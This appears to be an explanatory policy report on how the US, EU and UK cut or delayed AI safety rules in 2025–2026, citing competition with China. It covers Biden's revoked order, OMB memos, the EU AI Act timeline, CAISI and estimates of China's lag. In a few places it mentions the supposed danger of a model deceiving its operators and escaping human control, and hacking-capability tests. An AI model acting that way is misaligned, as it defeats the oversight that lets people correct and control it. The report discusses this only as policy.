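# AI deregulation and the race with China, 2025 to 2026

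## AI safety rules in force or promised at the end of 2024

Between January 2025 and December 2026, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom cut, delayed or shelved many of the AI safety rules they had written or promised. They justified this by citing competition with China and, in the EU and UK, often with the United States as well. Some rules lasted, and a few returned in 2026 after the hacking abilities of new models alarmed officials.

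In this report, a *safety constraint* is a legal or administrative duty on those who build or use AI, meant to prevent harm. The *competition argument* is the claim that governments should cut such duties because keeping them would let a rival country, usually China, take the lead in AI. The baseline for measuring the argument's effect is what existed at the end of 2024: a US presidential order, a European statute whose duties had not yet begun to apply, a promise of British rules, a few voluntary testing agreements and a Colorado law due to start in 2026.

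### The 2023 US executive order

On 30 October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies. Its main provision told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). This meant a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or escaping human control by deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to the version it sold.

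Nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so the order used computing power as a proxy. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At its maximum speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so a few weeks is more realistic. Such thresholds are meant to cover the most capable general models of their time, which are called frontier models.

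Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs and the security around them. They had to state who held the model's weights (its parameters) and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find dangerous behaviour, and what they had done in response. The rules did not stop a company from training or releasing a model, even if its test results were alarming.

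Congress had passed no AI safety statute that Biden could use to impose these duties, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to turn the survey into a standing duty. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), companies would notify the bureau every quarter of any qualifying training run planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. Public comment closed on 11 October 2024, but the bureau never issued a final rule.

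The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies, all of them rich, exceeded the proposal's thresholds. It estimated that the paperwork would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time jobs for the entire industry. The figure leaves out the cost of the tests themselves, and an agency proposing a rule has reason to keep its estimate low. Even so, ten times the estimated burden would be a small expense for a company able to afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

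In September 2024, the bureau also cited competition with other countries as a reason for the safety constraint. The Defense Production Act treats the international competitiveness of American industry as part of national defence, and the bureau argued that the government needed to know whether AI models were reliable and secure before putting them into military equipment. It also wanted to prepare for foreign adversaries using such models to develop weapons.

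In November 2023 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023) announced a US AI Safety Institute, which would handle testing and support the department's work under the order. The institute was placed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. Congress gave it an initial $10 million, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*, but passed no law requiring companies to cooperate with it, so the institute had to ask for access to their models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* reported. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted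 that the agreements were not legally binding.

### Rules for the government's own AI

The strictest American AI rules in force at the end of 2024 applied to the federal government. Shalanda Young, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set them out in two memos to agencies.

The first, M-24-10 of March 2024, dealt with AI that affects people's safety or rights, where an agency relies on its output as a principal basis for a decision. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for such systems or stop using them. An agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, and have someone outside the development team review the results. After launch, it had to monitor the system and withdraw it if the risks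 became unacceptable. OMB could grant an extension of up to a year, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The memo did not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies were exempt from the minimum practices.

M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), issued on 24 September 2024, applied these practices to federal purchasing. It required agencies to bring existing contracts for safety-impacting or rights-impacting AI into compliance by 1 December. For other AI contracts, it took effect 180 days after issue, on 23 March 2025, two months into the next presidency. Federal purchasing can shape what vendors build for everyone, so the memos had some reach beyond government. But both stated that they created no rights or obligations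 for the public, so an injured citizen could not enforce them.

### The European Union's AI Act

Most governments had met AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations, but the EU "opted for binding rules instead", as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024. It applies to anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, including American and Chinese developers.

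The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels, from banned uses down to the great majority of systems, such as spam filters, which carry little or no risk and which the Act does not regulate. The Act focuses on *high-risk systems*, and a system can qualify as one under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws for goods such as medical devices, machinery and toys. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety check. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and show that they comply before they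 sell the system.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many different tasks. The Council and the Parliament added this chapter to the Commission's 2021 proposal. All providers of these models must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Systemic risk means risk that comes from capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models and that could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

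Biden's order went further than the Act in requiring a laboratory to report training a powerful model even if it kept the model for its own use. The European rules would mostly not apply in that case, because Article 2, in the text of the Council of the European Union, exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market.

Legislators staggered the AI Act's start dates. The table gives the original dates, from *Application of the AI Act*, a schedule by BIPT, the Belgian telecoms regulator.

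| Part of the Act | Examples | Original start |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, scraping faces from the internet | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | Large language models | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | Hiring, credit, education, biometric identification | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency | Telling people they are talking to a machine, labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
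| High-risk systems, Annex I | Medical devices, machinery, toys | 2 August 2027 |

Fines under the EU's AI Act could reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for banned uses and 3% for most other breaches, according to SCL's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force*. For general-purpose models, the power to fine began only in August 2026, a year after the duties. The Act was in force on 31 December 2024, but none of its duties yet applied to developers. The EU has since moved both dates for the high-risk rules.

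### Britain's promise

The United Kingdom had no AI statute, and the Conservative government that left office in July 2024 did not yet want one. It expected existing regulators to apply general principles in their own fields, and it relied on persuasion for frontier models. At the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release, and Britain set up its own AI Safety Institute to do the testing.

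Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading laboratories had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. By the end of the year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their launches, but access still depended on each company's willingness to grant it.

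Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which set out the new British government's programme, said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and it listed no AI bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a law would come within the next year, making the voluntary testing agreements binding and giving the AI Safety Institute independence from ministers. There was still no draft at the end of 2024.

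### State laws, preemption and the first appeals to China

With Congress inactive, American states had begun to legislate. Colorado passed the broadest law in May 2024. It required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in consequential decisions, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open misgivings and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. They later postponed that date.

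California's legislature passed the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, SB 1047, in August 2024, Tech Monitor reported. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and submit to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost regardless of how they were used, and so might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He did not cite China as a reason.

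Some people in the technology industry had already cited China in arguing against proposed limits on AI, though no government had adopted those proposals. When researchers called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the largest models, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opposed it, saying it would simply benefit China. That June, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global dominance in it, and urged the West to develop the technology as fast as it could. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, but did not cite China as a reason.

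Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on an entire subject. This is called *preemption*. *Floor preemption* displaces state laws weaker than the federal standard but leaves stricter ones in force. A president cannot preempt state law by order alone, because the power must come from the Constitution or Congress. At the end of 2024, no federal AI statute preempted state law.

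Preemption removes a safety constraint when Congress displaces state law and puts little or nothing in its place, but it need not lower protection. The EU's AI Act similarly bars member states from adding restrictions of their own unless the Act allows them, and the opening recital in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024) gives this as one of the law's purposes. The Act also sets common duties in place of the national rules it excludes, and it lets member states keep or pass laws more favourable to workers.

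### How each kind of rule could be undone

At the end of 2024, no AI statute in the United States, the EU or the UK yet imposed duties on frontier developers that were in effect. The measures that did apply to them took weaker forms, and the differences between those forms later mattered a good deal.

A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, without a vote, hearing or comment period, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. A finished regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency that wants to repeal one must normally publish a new proposal, invite comment and be ready to defend its reasons in court. The failure to finish the Commerce rule was therefore a loss for the order's supporters. If the bureau had completed it in the autumn of 2024, the reporting duty would probably have outlasted the order by at least some months.

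The OMB memos were slightly more secure. Young had based them on the order and on two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, which require OMB to give agencies some guidance on AI. A new director could easily replace the memos but could not lawfully leave agencies without any guidance.

A voluntary agreement is not legally binding. Either side can walk away, and a company can comply slowly or late, as the British institute found. But nobody has to defend the agreement in a legislature, and it can survive a change of government if both sides still find it useful. A promise of legislation is even weaker, because a government that changes its mind has nothing to repeal and can simply not introduce a bill, without announcing the change.

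Statutes are the hardest to undo. Changing Colorado's law would take a vote of both chambers and the governor's signature, or federal preemption. Amending the AI Act takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council of member states. Repeal also becomes harder once duties apply, because some companies have already paid to comply and some citizens would notice if the duties were removed.

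A statute that has not yet taken effect has the same formal protection as one in force, but is much easier to weaken in practice. Legislators can postpone it without removing any duty or taking away a protection citizens already have, and companies that have not yet spent money on compliance have good reason to lobby for a delay. The EU's high-risk rules had a further weakness, because companies were supposed to show compliance through technical standards that did not yet exist. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to produce them by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline records that they missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025, which gave supporters of a delay an argument unrelated to China.

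## The revocation of the 2023 US order, January to June 2025

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Biden's AI order was item (ggg) of section 2, between an order on vaccination rules and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the text printed in the Federal Register (2025), Trump justified the revocations by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". He gave no reason specific to AI and did not mention China. He had promised during his campaign to repeal the AI order, as Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025) noted, so he had decided on this well before the events of late January that his advisers later used to defend it.

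Trump left some of Biden's AI policy in place on his first day in office. In *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, Pozza, Scott and Lerman (2025) pointed to two orders from Biden's last weeks that Trump did not revoke. One offered federal land for AI data centres, and the other dealt with cybersecurity, partly in response to threats from China. Trump replaced the data-centre order with his own in July 2025.

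### An order about dominance

On 23 January Trump signed a second order, this one only about AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It names no other country, though most readers in Washington would have thought of China as the rival that "dominance" implies. Trump did not argue that China would pull ahead if Biden's rules stayed, and the complaint about ideological bias had nothing to do with foreign competition. His fact sheet, which Route Fifty quoted, called Biden's rules burdensome and a threat to "American technological leadership".

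Order 14179 set up a review of existing AI policies. Its opening section states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies", but none of the later sections revokes any. Revoking an executive order does not cancel what agencies have already done under it, and by January 2025 agencies had done most of the work required by the 2023 order. Pozza and colleagues noted that, apart from a few deadlines in 2025, the Biden administration had reported its tasks complete. Trump therefore told his science adviser, his national security adviser and his special adviser for AI and crypto to review every action that agencies had taken under the 2023 order. If an action was or might be inconsistent with the policy of dominance, the agency had to suspend, revise or rescind it as far as the law allowed. If the agency could not do so immediately, it had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

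The order also gave the advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to produce an AI action plan, and gave the director of OMB 60 days to revise the two memos on the government's own use of AI.

### How China entered the case

On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, at about $5.6 million. That was surprisingly low, even though it left out research, salaries and the purchase of the chips. On 27 January, investors who had expected AI to need ever more expensive hardware sold shares in the chip designer Nvidia, which lost 17% of its value. The loss, nearly $600 billion, was the largest one-day loss any company had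 suffered on the US stock market.

Trump called DeepSeek's release of R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. The same day, David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that R1 proved Trump right to rescind Biden's order, which he had done a week earlier. Sacks argued that the order had hamstrung American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same to its own.

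DeepSeek's own figures do not support Sacks's point about the order. The company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words), using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each one. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the total comes to

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Training V3 took about a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations at which Biden's order required a report, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1 added comparatively little. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 were also far below the order's threshold for computing clusters. An American laboratory could have trained the same model under Biden's order without reporting it. But R1 showed that a Chinese laboratory could come within months of the American leaders, which made any delay look riskier than it had a week earlier.

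Vice President JD Vance made the administration's case on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. He told the other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and his examples of bad regulation were European. Elsewhere in the speech, he referred to China without naming it when he cautioned governments against relying on cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes. He presented China mainly as a dangerous supplier and did not explicitly connect it to the case against safety rules.

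The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which about 60 countries signed, including China. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The declaration was not binding and contained little on the risks of frontier models, so refusing to sign it removed no safety constraint. But it was a change from 2023, when all three countries had signed the declaration at Bletchley.

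### Developer reporting

Developers' duty to report their most powerful models ended with Biden's order, but some had already reported by then. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department was compelling companies to provide information, including safety test results. Mayer Brown (2024) concluded that the announcement referred to a mandatory survey that month. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, the department had collected initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers by September. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) says companies had reported their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The department did not name the companies,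 and it treated such answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act.

Developers had to report under the order through a survey, but the proposed quarterly reports never began. The reporting duty was aimed at future models. Its 10^26 threshold would have covered few models in September 2024, since the department's notice in the Federal Register put it above "all or virtually all models in use".

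The proposed rule had looked fairly secure in October 2024. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, expected it to survive unless the next administration scrapped it, partly because the companies had not fought it. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted the department to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Bullock found that none of the leading laboratories that commented had objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Companies have reasons to be polite to a regulator, but their response did not suggest that they expected the rule to make them lose their lead.

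Among other critics, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the Defense Production Act was an emergency law and that the government should not use it in peacetime to question private companies about matters with no direct link to military production. Bullock thought this legal argument was weak, because Congress had defined national defence very broadly and presidents of both parties had stretched the Act before. A better objection was that the rule was open-ended. It listed topics the department would ask about but allowed it to ask about anything else, so the burden on companies could have grown. On the day of the revocation, though, the only survey was almost a year old and the rule was still a proposal.

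Revocation did not touch the Defense Production Act itself. Any president could use the same power to send developers another survey without asking Congress.

### The government's own use of AI

OMB replaced both of Young's memos on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. The new rules on agency use, M-25-21, differed in tone from the old ones. AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a copy of the memo in a public database of AI policy, opens with instructions to remove bureaucratic requirements and adopt AI faster, while keeping safeguards for civil rights and privacy. In a statement that the White House (2025) published with the memos, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for the government's slow adoption of AI.

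OMB kept most of the old requirements. Every agency still needed a chief AI officer, and larger agencies still needed a board to oversee AI. Agencies also still had to publish lists of how they used AI, which a statute separately required. Young had divided risky uses into those affecting safety and those affecting rights, with additional duties for the second group. OMB merged them into one category, "high-impact" AI, with a single set of minimum practices. The table compares the two versions.

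| Practice | Young's memo, March 2024 | OMB's memo, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment and independent review | Required | Required, and an official must sign to accept the risk |
| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required for AI affecting rights | No specific test, but the assessment must cover civil rights |
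| Telling people when AI led to a decision against them | Required for AI affecting rights | No requirement |
| Human review and appeal | Required for AI affecting rights, where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Required for AI affecting rights, where practicable | Only in pilot projects, when possible |
| Consulting the public | Agencies must consult affected communities | Agencies must offer a way to send feedback, where appropriate |
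| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found the continuity "more striking than the change". That is right about the general structure, partly because statute required OMB to keep some guidance in place. But the cuts fell heavily on the old memo's protections for people subject to government decisions. For example, someone whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for benefit fraud lost the right under OMB policy to be told that AI was involved, which made the decision harder to appeal. These cuts fit Trump's complaint about ideological bias better than any worry about China, because China gains nothing when an American agency tells a citizen why it stopped a payment.

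By rescinding Young's memo and giving agencies another year to comply, OMB also suspended a safety constraint already in force. It exempted pilot projects of limited size and length if the chief AI officer certified them and the agency followed the minimum practices where practicable.

The new memo also made a less visible change to who decides which AI uses count as risky. Both memos list uses that agencies must presume the rules cover, such as identifying criminal suspects or screening job applicants. Under Young's memo, only the chief AI officer could remove a listed use from the rules, after a documented risk assessment, and could not delegate the decision. The new memo let another appropriate official do so by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, though the agency still had to publish a summary. The list also became shorter. Brookings noted that it lost entries on election infrastructure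 and on copying a person's likeness without consent.

That discretion mattered when the deadline arrived on 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by then and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Several agencies, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some of their uses or still had work to do, and FedScoop found that a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which use AI in policing and immigration, were among those behind in publishing updated lists of their AI.

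Federal hiring shows how the definition of high-impact AI can limit what the rules cover without an amendment. OMB's memo presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a "principal basis" for screening or hiring federal staff. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that only supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Supporting a decision is hard to distinguish from forming its principal basis when a manager has hundreds of applications that software has already ranked.

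Brookings reported that the companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, applied to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025. The memo barred vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent, a protection that Young's March 2024 memo had only recommended agencies consider. It also pressed agencies to buy American AI. This preference is the clearest sign of competition with other countries in the two memos, and it does not affect how safe a system has to be.

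### NIST guidance and the safety institute

NIST's voluntary guidance stayed in circulation after the revocation, and companies could keep using it. The general framework for managing AI risk dates from January 2023, before Biden's order, and the later guidance on generative AI had no legal force to revoke. The action plan of July 2025 called for changes to the general framework.

Trump asked for a stronger rule in one area, the screening of synthetic DNA. Biden's order had led to a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences, a precaution against AI-assisted bioweapons. In a May 2025 order on biological research, Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework and told them to add enforcement terms.

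Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February, and Reuters reported that the American delegation to the Paris AI summit would include none of the institute's technical staff. The institute ran a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other groups. In March, Wired reported that a new agreement for the consortium's members had dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked them to work on reducing ideological bias.

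On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new body in its title as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's testing was voluntary, so it is unclear what limits he was removing.

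Lutnick narrowed the scope of its work more than he reduced it. He said CAISI would evaluate "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Those dangers had also been central to Biden's order. Lutnick did not list another danger named in that order, that a model might deceive its operators and escape their control.

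He also gave the centre the job of testing foreign models as well as American ones, looking for malign influence through adversaries' AI, and opposing what he considered burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments. China thus became a reason to keep a testing body that the administration might otherwise have closed. The centre stayed inside NIST (2025) as industry's main point of contact for testing, and the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued after the change of name. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the result. Its statement, which appears in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the result a continuation of the institute's core mission and credited support from both parties and from industry.

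## The argument that safety rules would lose a race with China

Trump revoked Biden's order without mentioning China, and Sacks supplied that reason a week later. Over the following months, administration officials, Republicans in Congress and some AI companies turned it into a general argument against safety constraints. They put it in different ways, but the steps are roughly these:

1. The country that leads in AI will have the greater economic and military power.
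2. America's lead over China is small.
3. Safety constraints slow American developers by enough to matter.
4. China will not put equal limits on its own developers.
5. The United States should therefore cut its safety constraints and avoid adding new ones.

### The case in its supporters' words

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, gave one of the fullest versions of this argument on 8 May 2025, at a hearing with executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. "The country that leads in AI will shape the 21st century global order," he said in his opening statement, printed in the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Later that day he told Fox News Digital that the winner would dominate the coming decades "both economically and militarily", as *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted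 Cruz* reported.

Cruz cited Europe as evidence that regulation is costly. He said that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He also cited a European Commission report that EU firms get only 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups. His model was Congress's approach to the internet in the 1990s, which included a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes that kept states from fragmenting online commerce. He objected even to official guidance on best practice, which he called "something out of Orwell". Before the hearing, he said that America should out-innovate China and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", according to Fox Business' *Top AI CEOs to testify at Senate hearing convened by Cruz* (2025).

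OpenAI had made a more careful case in March 2025, in its submission for the White House's AI action plan. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that DeepSeek had shown the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He counted 781 state AI bills that year and listed state regulation among China's strategic advantages, because such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. For example, a state law could burden OpenAI while anyone could still download DeepSeek's model.

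Lehane proposed that companies could volunteer to have their models tested for national security risks and, in return, should get protection from state laws on frontier models. He acknowledged that this protection would need an act of Congress. OpenAI would have gained a good deal from this bargain, because it would have replaced mandatory duties with a partnership the company could leave.

Sacks's main argument was about time. In June 2026 he said that the United States could lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A month later the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in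 some coding tests. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" over AI, and that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

The argument is hardest to answer when its supporters combine Sacks's point about time with Lehane's about enforcement. If the lead is only a few months, a modest delay could use up much of it. And if the rival publishes its models' weights, an American regulator can hold back a dangerous model at home but cannot stop a similar one from arriving from abroad soon afterwards. America would then give up its lead for only a few months of safety.

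### What a lead is worth

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft and one of Cruz's own witnesses, gave the committee a different account of how countries gain from technology. He said the countries that benefited most from iron-working, electricity and computing were those that put them to use fastest and most widely, which were not always the ones that invented them. He also wanted America to win at invention, but most of his advice was about training workers, building power lines and keeping the trust of foreign customers.

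If Smith is right, a few months' lead with the best model matters less than Cruz suggested, and public confidence matters more. Sacks has also worried about public attitudes, warning in January 2026 that pessimism could make America lose the race (Bove 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). The think tank CSIS drew the opposite policy lesson in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. It cited polls in which Americans wanted federal regulation even if it slowed innovation, and argued that light regulation could undermine American dominance by leaving public distrust in place.

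Smith's history is less reassuring about military power. A model that can break into computer networks is useful to an intelligence agency as soon as it works, even if ordinary businesses never adopt it. A small lead could also grow if AI speeds up AI research. It is therefore plausible that leadership matters, especially for security. But this does not show which rules to cut, because an army also needs to know that its models are reliable, as the Commerce Department argued in 2024.

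### How far behind China is

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single index and uses it to measure how long Chinese models took to match each level reached by American ones. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

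CAISI, the US government's testing unit, used a method borrowed from school examinations. It treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI (2026) estimated the ability of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, scored 800, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from eight months earlier. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. On this scale, a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its score, and the odds triple with every 200 points. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve more than nine in ten of the tasks on which V4 Pro had an even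 chance.

The estimated gap depended heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to publish, while CAISI put the gap at eight months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen, though CAISI belongs to a department whose job is to promote American technology.

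The gap also differs between skills. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) described an analysis of hacking ability in models with downloadable weights by AISI, Britain's testing institute. The two best models, both Chinese, matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis (2026), a composite index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, found the model well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on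 a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It failed to take full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank report, gives Kimi K3 a score of 158 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 163. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 154 in November 2025. If American scores rose steadily from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5, they passed 158 in about February 2026, so Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind overall when it came out.

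| Estimate | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| British AISI, July 2026, in Clark | Hacking, models with downloadable weights | 4 to 7 months |
| Rough calculation from SCSP and Epoch AI | General ability, Kimi K3 | About 5 months |

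Some measures show almost no gap. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", Business Today (2026) reported. But converting a difference in scores into a lead in months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released to the public. Anthropic, for example, had given only selected partners access to its strongest hacking model, Mythos, since April 2026.

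Sacks is right that the lead is small, although his own estimates of it grew. In June 2025 he put it at "maybe three to six months", as PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* reported, and a year later at six to nine. But he has not shown that safety rules made it small. China's lag in hacking ability shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, when American developers faced almost no binding federal safety duties. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, made the same objection in *An open letter to David Sacks*, arguing that China was closing the gap but that American over-regulation was not the reason.

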